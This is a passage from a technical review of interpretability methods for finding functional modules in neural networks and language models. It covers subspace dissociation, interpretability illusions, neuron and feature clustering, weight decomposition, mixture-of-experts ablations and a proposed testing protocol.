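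A simpler method failed on these networks. Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and another for colour. The two directions were almost perpendicular and predicted the signals well ($R^2$ of 0.77 and 0.76), but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Like probes, this method can find information that the network doesn't need.

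Loss of the task signal probably doesn't fully explain the result for Anti and DM1. The network receives a separate input that specifies the task. Zeroing a block could impair Anti by erasing that signal, even if the block contained none of the machinery for Anti. But the same should then happen with any pair of tasks, and it didn't happen with DM1 and a version of DM1 that adds a delay, where the best index was 0.00 in the tanh network.

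### Syntax and meaning in language models

Pretrained language models have no labelled tasks of this kind, so Saha and colleagues trained $Q$ on pairs of sentences. One partner of each sentence was a paraphrase, and the other had the same grammatical template but different words. The loss for the meaning subspace is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_i^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j^{-})/\tau\big)}$$

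where $z_i$ is the sentence's position in that subspace, $z_i^{+}$ is that of its paraphrase, the $z_j^{-}$ belong to other sentences, and $\tau$ is a constant. It is low when each sentence lies closer to its paraphrase than to the others. The syntax subspace has the same loss, with the template partner in place of the paraphrase.

The test used 627 new sentences. For meaning, each subspace was used to pick out a sentence's paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same template. For syntax, each was used to pick out the template partner among 70 paraphrases. Each score is the difference in accuracy between the subspace that matches the task and the other subspace, divided by the accuracy of the matching one. If the syntax subspace found the template partner 80 per cent of the time and the meaning subspace 8 per cent, the syntax score would be 0.9. The table gives the scores for the nearest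 neighbour, with syntax first and meaning second.

| Model | Disjoint units | Rotated subspaces | Bounded linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

Rotation accounts for most of the difference, as expected if the residual stream has no preferred axes. In GPT-2 XL, assigning coordinates to syntax or meaning gave no benefit.

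These tests measure retrieval. Saha and colleagues did not remove the syntax subspace from a running language model to see whether it then made grammatical errors but still processed meaning correctly, though they name behavioural tests as a natural next step. So far, the scores show that two kinds of information are separable in the model's activations, which is closer to what a good probe establishes than to a double dissociation.

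The scores also have two weaknesses. They are ratios, so accuracies of 95 and 5 per cent give almost the same score as accuracies of 20 and 1 per cent. The subspaces may also be sorting sentences by vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that paraphrases often share words but argue that template partners share very few. However, they counted only identical tokens in the same position. In their examples, a sentence about whales and one about birds both contain "through", "their" and "when". If a content word in one sentence takes up an extra token, every later word shifts by one position and no longer counts as shared. The model's activations were averaged over the whole sentence, so position hardly affects them, and a subspace that detects these function words could score well without representing grammar.

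### Whether the search creates the separation

A large enough family of matrices might contain one that separates almost anything. Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this, the best of which use pairs of tasks that should not separate. One variant of DM1 adds a delay, so it requires some memory as well as the same comparison. Another uses the same comparison but requires the network to ignore some of its input. Even with the most favourable settings for the linear map, the index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052, compared with 0.70 and 0.47 for Anti and DM1.

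They also tested 100 random maps for each of the ten motion and colour networks. Each random map stretched the activity by the same factors as the learned map, but in random directions. The average index was 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.261 for the learned maps in this comparison. When they shuffled the right answers before learning the map, the index was 0.010.

An image model, Swin-Base, gave similar results. The researchers separated an image's content from its artistic style, again using retrieval. Images in the same style were 1.1 times as likely to be neighbours in the style subspace as in the content subspace when the subspaces had to use disjoint sets of units, 7.2 times as likely after a rotation, and 16.1 times as likely after a linear map. With shuffled labels, the ratio stayed close to 1 in all three cases. The method also failed to separate the content of handwritten digits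 from which digit they showed, which was the correct result because the content determines the digit.

So flexibility alone doesn't produce a dissociation. But the controls were run only on recurrent networks and an image model. The language models had none, although a shuffled-pair test would be easy to run on them.

The procedure also somewhat favours high scores. Every 100 rounds of training, the researchers computed a rough version of the index, and they kept the matrix that scored best. The candidates included the starting matrix, which often came from a stricter level. A more flexible level was therefore unlikely to score much worse than a stricter one, so the procedure partly determines the order of the levels, but it does not determine the size of the jump from 0.08 to 0.37.

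### Subspaces that mislead

Even a subspace found with the right labels can have an effect for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. The first copies the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is always zero, but the output would change if it did. The third copies the input and passes it to the output, so it accounts for the network's entire output.

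If the output gives the second unit a weight of 2 and the third a weight of 1, an input of 1 produces the activations $(1, 0, 1)$ and an output of 1. An experimenter then copies in the activity from an input of 3, but only along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. This changes the activations to $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output to 3, the same output as if the experimenter had replaced the third unit. The output changes because the copying adds part of the difference in the first unit to the second unit, which is normally inactive. The direction therefore seems to carry the signal, even though the third unit has not changed.

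An ablation would be just as misleading. Removing that direction from $(1,0,1)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output falls to 0. The experimenter would conclude that the network needs this direction to do its task, although the network had never depended on it.

One check is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and repeat the intervention. In the example, this leaves only the second unit. Its value is zero for both inputs, so the intervention does nothing, which reveals the illusion. A similar effect to the original would have been evidence against an illusion. Another check is to measure how much activity along the remaining part varies across ordinary inputs, since activity along a dormant pathway hardly varies.

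Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such cases. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that the 2023 work attributed one result in a real model to a dormant pathway, and that Wu and colleagues disputed this. Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a more general account, based on the puzzling published finding that copying a learned part of a model's state from one input to another often changes the output more than copying the whole state does.

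Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two states and $w$ the gradient of the output. To a first approximation, copying the whole state changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$, and copying only the part along a unit direction $d$ changes it by

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together move the output the opposite way. In a two-dimensional example with $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$, the whole state has an effect of 1, the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. With $w = (0,1)$, copying the whole state does nothing, but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the same illusion as in the three-unit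 network.

A training objective that rewards larger effects favours such directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to reverse the model's verdict on a film review moved the last state's output three times as far as copying that entire state did. Training directions to match the effect of copying the whole state instead removed most of the excess in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Inside the networks, trained directions also had effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect, mostly because they changed which positions attention heads attended to.

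For modules, this means that a strong effect from a learned subspace is weak evidence unless it is compared with the effect of an unlearned intervention. This is less of a problem for Saha and colleagues' method than for methods that train on the effect itself, because their loss rewards information rather than damage, although they did consider damage when choosing among matrices. Non-perpendicular subspaces add another risk, since removing one by an oblique projection can lengthen the remaining vector and push the network into unusual states. Some of the linear maps learned for the image model had condition numbers of around 10,000, high enough for this to happen. The result of 0.37 after a rotation is therefore somewhat more reliable than the 0.47 after a linear map, though neither result includes a check for dormant pathways.

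### Parts that are active together

Another approach is to let patterns of activity define the parts. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted all the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models and a collection of prompts into $K$ groups at once. Each group contains some neurons $U_k$ and the prompts $S_k$ that activate them. The algorithm moves neurons and prompts between groups to maximise

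$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}}_{\text{activity within groups}} \times \underbrace{\frac{K}{\sum_k 1/(|U_k||S_k|)}}_{\text{balance of sizes}}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the average size of neuron $i$'s standardised activation on prompt $j$. The second factor stops the algorithm from creating one huge group and many tiny ones.

The groups correspond to recognisable skills such as programming, mathematics and writing. With more groups, programming splits into narrower skills, such as debugging. A heat map shows that each set of neurons is most active on its own prompts, which Yu and colleagues take as clear evidence of separate modules.

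But the algorithm requires every neuron to belong to exactly one group, so the lack of overlap is not a finding. The algorithm also maximises the bright diagonal in the heat map, and some diagonal would appear even in random data. The researchers then used the average activity of each group to predict the type of new prompts. With ten groups in the 7-billion-parameter model, the best classifier was right 77.5 per cent of the time. The best standard clustering method reached 75.9 per cent, so this division is only slightly more informative than others. The evidence also covers only activity, so the groups are only candidates for ablation.

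Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used a different unit, the sparse autoencoder feature, and did intervene. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many have a recognisable meaning. The dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features per layer.

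The researchers gave the model prompts such as a question about China's capital and kept the five most active features at each token. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt correlated above 0.9, and discarded features that were active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text. They treated each connected group that remained as a candidate module.

A high correlation is weak evidence that features form a module. If two features are active only on the word "China" in a prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each one activates. The groups may therefore contain little more than features that respond to the same word, so the case for modules depends on the interventions.

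Removing the features for China changed the model's top answer from "Beijing", which had a probability of 97 per cent, to "Madrid", which is also a capital. When another country's features were also amplified, the model answered for that country in 96 per cent of cases. Replacing one type of question with another, such as capital with language, worked in 93 per cent of cases, and replacing both country and question type worked in 90 per cent. Using only the most important feature from each group reduced these rates to 83, 83 and 75 per cent, so the other features also contribute. The method worked much less well for verbs. Replacing one verb with another succeeded in 48 per cent of cases, and replacing one transformation, such as past tense, with another succeeded in only 23 per cent.

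Deng and colleagues also measured the model's accuracy on questions unrelated to the removed features. It was 100 per cent on all three kinds of task before removal.

| Features removed | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Translation | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Verb changes | 73 | 64 | 63 |

This damage matrix is incomplete because its diagonal leaves out questions that overlap with the removed features, so all nine entries show unintended damage. Together with the changed answers, the entries support selective effects for country facts and, to a lesser extent, for translation. The verb features are not selective, since removing them lowered the score on country facts by 27 points.

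The country features differ mostly in the information they carry. The features for China and for another country can be swapped in questions about capitals, currencies and languages, which suggests that the same later components read both. The groups of features for question types, which lie mostly in later layers, are closer to a step of computation. But they are also directions in the residual stream, so, as with concept erasure, it is unclear which components use them.

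Deng and colleagues' method also excludes frequently active features, which the tasks share. In preliminary tests, removing these features from the model made its output incoherent, so the selective groups seem to depend on activity that the model uses for every task. The researchers chose the final groups partly by hand, sometimes after seeing what removing them did. But they tested the swaps on prompts with new wording, so the groups are less likely to fit only the original prompts.

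### Pieces of the weights

A module could also be a part of the weights, whatever neurons or heads those weights belong to. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix of a small language model into simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c v_c u_c^\top + D$$

Each piece reads the activity along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along one direction, $u_c$. $D$ is a remainder that training keeps small. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The pieces of an attention layer can span several heads.

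There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. The method looks for one in which the model needs as few pieces as possible for any given token. A separate network gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token, and the pieces are then weakened:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, v_c u_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay, while a piece with an importance of 0 can be weakened by any amount. The remainder $D$ counts as another piece. No permitted choice of $m_c$ should change the model's predictions much. There are too many choices to try them all, so training uses random ones and also searches for those that do the most harm.

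This is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. And if two pieces are backups for each other, so that either can do a job alone, the model fails when both are removed, so at least one has to count as important.

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They report that most pieces are easy to interpret, including some parts of the attention computation that span several heads. As a demonstration, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

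They didn't test whether the pieces form functional modules for different kinds of task. They assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and say that a network without this modularity couldn't be decomposed. The training also penalises pieces that are important too often, so some specialisation is built into the method. But this specialisation is tested, unlike that of the non-overlapping groups of neurons in the Qwen models. If the model used every weight on every input, no small set of pieces could reproduce its predictions under the most harmful ablations.

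A single piece is much smaller than a module for French or arithmetic. Braun and colleagues have a way to combine pieces into larger components, but they rarely needed it. To look for larger modules, one could average each piece's importance separately over French text, code and arithmetic, then remove together all the pieces that matter only for French, for example. The model they decomposed may be too small for this test. It is about half the size of GPT-2 Small, which could hardly do the reasoning tasks that revealed separate neurons in larger models.

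## How to design a test that separates the hypotheses

Selective damage, flat damage and successful probes can each come from more than one kind of network. If the stream has only two numbers, we can work out by hand which tests distinguish these networks.

### Three networks with two numbers each

Suppose each question involves a number that is either 1 or 4, and a network has to answer "low" or "high", with the cutoff at 2.5. On task A the number is $a$, and $b$ is 0. On task B the number is $b$, and $a$ is 0. Three networks answer every question correctly:

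- Network 1 stores $(a,\ b)$. Task A reads the first number and task B the second.
- Network 2 stores $((a+b)/\sqrt2,\ (a-b)/\sqrt2)$, like the rotated stream in the previous section. Task A reads along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and task B along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$.
- Network 3 stores $(x,\ t)$. Here $x$ is the number in the question, whichever task it belongs to, and both tasks read it. The topic label $t$ is 3 on task A and 0 on task B, and neither task uses it.

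Networks 1 and 2 have a module for each task, and network 3 has none. The stored numbers could be two coordinates of the residual stream or the activations of two neurons, since the arithmetic is the same.

The table shows each test's results. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy, for task A and then task B. A loss of 50 means the network gives the same answer every time.

| Test | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
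|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the two numbers on task A | 2.5 and 0 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 2.5 and 3 |
| Average size of the two numbers on task B | 0 and 2.5 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 2.5 and 0 |
| Accuracy of a linear topic probe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss from zeroing the first number | 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Loss from zeroing the second number | 0 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 |
| Loss from removing the direction task A reads | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 |
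| Loss from removing the direction task B reads | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

Activity is misleading for two of the three networks. In network 2, both numbers are equally large on both tasks, so activity doesn't reveal the modules. In network 3, the second number is active only on task A and so looks specialised for that task, but zeroing it changes no answers. The probe identifies the topic perfectly in all three networks, so the experimenter can't use it to tell them apart.

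Zeroing single numbers finds the modules in network 1 but misses them in network 2. In network 2, zeroing either number halves the value each task reads, so a 4 becomes a 2 and falls below the cutoff. Removing the direction that a task reads gives the correct result for all three networks.

In a real model the experimenter has to search for that direction, and the search can go wrong. Suppose it settles on $(3,4)/5$ in network 3, a direction that mixes the number with the label. After its removal, both tasks read

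$$x' = 0.64x - 0.48t$$

On task B the label is 0, so a 4 becomes 2.56 and the answer is still right. On task A the label lowers the reading by a further 1.44, so a 4 becomes 1.12 and the network always answers "low". Removing the perpendicular direction $(4,-3)/5$ leaves $0.36x + 0.48t$, which breaks task B but not task A. Together, the two removals produce a perfect double dissociation even though both tasks use the same mechanism.

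This result depends on replacing the removed part with zero. If the experimenter instead replaces it with its average on the same task, the label keeps its usual effect, and neither removal causes errors on either task. In networks 1 and 2, removing the direction that a task reads still harms only that task. Using a separate average for each task therefore distinguishes a real module from a label that has affected the result.

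Testing for redundancy requires zeroing components together as well as one at a time. If a network stores $(x, x)$ and both tasks read the larger of the two numbers, zeroing one number harms neither task, but zeroing both numbers ruins both tasks.

### What each hypothesis predicts

In a transformer, neurons and attention heads take the place of the single numbers, and sets of directions take the place of the single directions. For two domains, the four hypotheses predict:

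| Test | Neuron modules | Subspace modules | Shared machinery with topic labels | Redundant distributed processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic probe | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | May succeed |
| Activity of single neurons | Differs between domains | May hardly differ | Differs in neurons that carry the label | Hardly differs |
| Removing one domain's neurons | Harms that domain | Harms both | Harms both or neither | Does little harm |
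| Removing one domain's subspace | Harms that domain | Harms that domain | Harms both or neither | Does little harm |
| Removing the backups as well | Harms that domain more | Harms that domain more | Harms both or neither | Harms both severely |

The last three rows can separate the hypotheses if the experimenter knows how much damage to expect by chance. The first two do little to separate them because the hypotheses make overlapping predictions there. A shared workspace is compatible with any of the four hypotheses, and would appear as an additional set of directions whose removal harms multi-step tasks in every domain.

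### A protocol

1. Choose tasks matched for difficulty and vocabulary. One way to match vocabulary is to ask two questions about the same passage. After a story in which Ali drops his sister's favourite glass, a physical question asks what happens to the glass and a social one asks how his sister feels. Accuracy should be similar in both domains and well above chance, as it was for Han and colleagues, whose averages ranged from 81 per cent for physical tasks to 85 per cent for language. The tasks should also lose accuracy at a similar rate after random removals. The form of the answer has to match too. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* reports that the most important neurons for multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same content overlapped by only 35 per cent on average, compared with 61 to 67 per cent for two samples in the same format.

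2. Select the parts on one set of tasks and test them on others. Holding back some questions is not enough, because questions written from the same template share more than their domain. Testing on a different task, as Han and colleagues did, is better, and a different family of tasks would be safer still. The experimenter should also fix the sets and the standard for a module before removing anything. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) did this in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, where they also allowed "not modular" as a possible verdict.

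3. Compare the damage with that from random parts of equal number and activity. Armstrong and colleagues matched the number but not the activity, so their selected neurons may simply have contributed more to the stream than the random ones. A suitable measure of a neuron's contribution is

    $$I_n = \lVert w_n\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t a_n(t)^2}$$

    where $a_n(t)$ is its activation at token $t$ and $w_n$ is the vector it adds to the stream. Each selected neuron then gets a random counterpart from the same layer with a similar $I_n$ on the test questions. With $R$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(R+1)$, so ten sets can't give a value below 0.09 and at least a hundred are preferable. A second baseline uses parts that the same method selected for something else. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), switching off experts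 chosen for a different question did only slightly more harm than switching off random ones, while the experts chosen for the question itself did much more. The method was therefore not just picking experts that matter for everything.

4. Use several replacement values. Zero, the average over all text, the average on the same task, and the value on another version of the question each have different weaknesses. A result that appears only with zeros could come from a label, as in network 3, and one that appears only with the other version's value could come from pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

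5. Remove suspected backups jointly. After removing the first set, the experimenter ranks the remaining parts again in the damaged model, adds those that have become more important for the domain, and repeats until the damage to that domain stops growing. Ranking parts only in the intact model misses most backups, as the name-copying heads of GPT-2 Small showed. The other domains should be tested after every round, and the random sets have to grow at the same rate.

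6. Report the whole damage matrix with uncertainty. It should include domains that played no part in the selection, since only the additional mathematics test revealed that Armstrong and colleagues' code neurons serve more than code. The sum of two domains' selectivities, which cancels differences in fragility, is not enough as a summary. In the invented damage matrix from the first section, it is 17 points for arithmetic and physics, although removing the arithmetic neurons hurts physics more than removing the physics neurons does. The double dissociation index of Saha and colleagues is zero for the same pair. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole tasks, because questions within a task tend to succeed or fail together.

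7. Repeat the test with subspaces. Steps 2 to 6 stay the same, but the experimenter learns directions instead of choosing neurons. The control with shuffled answers and the check for dormant pathways then become essential.

### Experts as positive controls

If this protocol found no modules in an ordinary transformer, the model might have none or the method might be too weak to find them. A positive control is a model known to contain modules, so the method ought to detect them there.

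Mixture-of-experts models may be a less natural choice than they seem, because training determines what each expert does. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports that experts appear to specialise in narrow operations rather than whole subjects. Experts in early layers handle word forms, those in later layers handle syntax and then specific knowledge, such as patent and legal citations, and those in the last layers handle formatting.

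A single expert can also hold neurons for several domains. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* covers six models and text from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. The researchers selected the 6.25 per cent of neurons that contributed most in each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent. Between 13 and 23 per cent of experts, depending on the model, held 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons selected for only one domain. Tokens from a domain were also more likely to go to the experts rich in its neurons. But these experts contained neurons for other domains too, so removing a whole expert would usually damage performance in more than one domain.

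Salomone and colleagues removed whole experts from Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, of which the router chooses eight for each token. For each of six domains, they used routing to identify the 16 experts most associated with it, then prevented the router from choosing them, so other experts took their place. The table shows the rise in prediction loss, in nats. For comparison, the random-experts column gives the average rise in the same domain from removing about ten random sets of 16 experts, plus two standard deviations.

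| Experts removed | Own domain | Random experts | Worst effect on another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given |

Salomone and colleagues counted a set as a module if removing it harmed performance in its own domain more than random removals did, and harmed no other domain more than a third as much. On the point estimates, Arabic, Spanish and mathematics passed, though Spanish passed by only 0.002, and code failed by 0.009. Only Arabic passed once they accounted for the confidence intervals, and a version of the model with unrounded weights gave the same result. They conclude that apparent modularity mostly disappears under careful testing.

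Their baseline weakens this conclusion. Removing the Spanish experts raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, but removing random experts could raise it by up to 0.64. The spillover from Spanish to Arabic may therefore be only the general damage from losing 16 experts. The same applies to the mathematics experts, whose removal raised the loss on general text by 0.08, compared with up to 0.19 for random experts. If they had subtracted the random damage from every entry, as Armstrong and colleagues did, Spanish and mathematics would probably have looked more selective. Removing the code experts raised the loss on mathematics slightly more than any random removal did, so code is a better candidate for real overlap.

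The evidence for Arabic is also incomplete, because the last column compares languages only with other languages and skills only with other skills. It doesn't show whether losing the Arabic experts harms mathematics.

Removing the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics problems and by 11 points on general questions. This suggests shared machinery, but the 16-point drop amounts to only four problems out of 25. Removing the code experts made code harder to predict but had no effect on accuracy on 60 programming problems. An experimenter should therefore measure both the accuracy of the model's answers and how well it predicts text, using many more questions.

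Salomone and colleagues checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which earlier work had found to use separate experts for languages and tasks. As expected, the sets of experts for two languages overlapped by 0.60, and those for a language and a task by 0.19. But they report only the routing for this model, so the check supports how they chose experts, not their ablations. They acknowledge that they had no negative control.

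### A model with assigned modules

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) provides a better control because each module in its model has an intended function. The researchers copied every block of a pretrained transformer four times, including its attention heads, to make experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. At each layer, a router sends each token to one of the four experts, which all share the residual stream.

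The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 worked answers in which GPT-4o had assigned each phrase to one of the four domains. Only the matching expert's MLP processed each phrase's tokens. They then froze the experts and trained the router on the same answers. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without domain labels, and the experts largely kept their roles. They did this with five models of up to 3 billion parameters.

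Removing the logic expert greatly reduced performance on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert, which was most active in the early layers, caused large losses on nearly every task, as one would expect if the other experts depend on it. Even a model with built-in modules therefore has a damage matrix with large losses across almost all of one row, so an experimenter shouldn't require every unintended loss to be near zero.

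Results were less clear-cut on broader tests, where some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several. The ablations also lack a dedicated test of social reasoning, so they don't show that removing the social expert harms social tasks while removing the logic expert does not. That evidence would be needed before the model could serve as a control for social modules.

Because the modules are known, researchers can also use the model to test the localizers from *The LLM Language Network*. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the most responsive 10 per cent of units across all experts, then checked which experts those units belonged to. The localizer for demanding reasoning correctly picked out the logic expert. The language localizer favoured the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The social inference localizer often missed the social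 expert, though it did better in the larger model. Failing to find social modules in an ordinary transformer with this localizer is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

Two comparison models from the same study, both trained on the same data, are close to negative controls. One has four experts per layer but no assigned domains, and the other is an ordinary transformer. Either could have developed its own modules, so finding modules in them would not necessarily be a false positive. But if a method found the same four modules equally strongly in all three models, it would not be detecting the assigned roles.

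The control is also rather easy to pass, because an expert that the router doesn't choose contributes nothing. A harder version would blend the experts in known proportions, for example by giving the chosen expert 70 per cent of the weight and each of the others 10 per cent. Making the weights gradually more equal would show how much the experts can overlap before the method misses the modules.

### Results that would count against each hypothesis

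These apply to one pair of domains at a time, since a model could have separate neurons for Chinese and English but shared machinery for biology and law. They also assume that the method has found the modules in a control model with a similar degree of overlap.

Neuron modules would be in doubt if removing a domain's neurons never harmed that domain more than the other, however many neurons were removed and even with their backups removed too. If removing a domain's subspace from the same model did harm that domain more than the other, the modules would be like those in network 2.

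The strongest evidence against subspace modules would be a search that separates the two domains no better with the real answers than with shuffled ones. This result has to hold for subspaces of several sizes and at several layers, because two computations can share directions at one layer and use different ones at another.

One test is to replace each removed part with its average value on the same task, then check whether a double dissociation holds on new tasks. The replacement preserves the topic label's usual effect, so any damage has to come from losing information about the particular question. If both tasks used the same machinery, that loss should impair performance on both, so shared machinery with topic labels can't easily explain a double dissociation under these conditions.

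If processing is redundant and distributed, removing more backups should eventually damage performance in both domains. If performance in one domain instead fell to chance while the other lost no more than it did from matched random removals, the backups would belong to a module.
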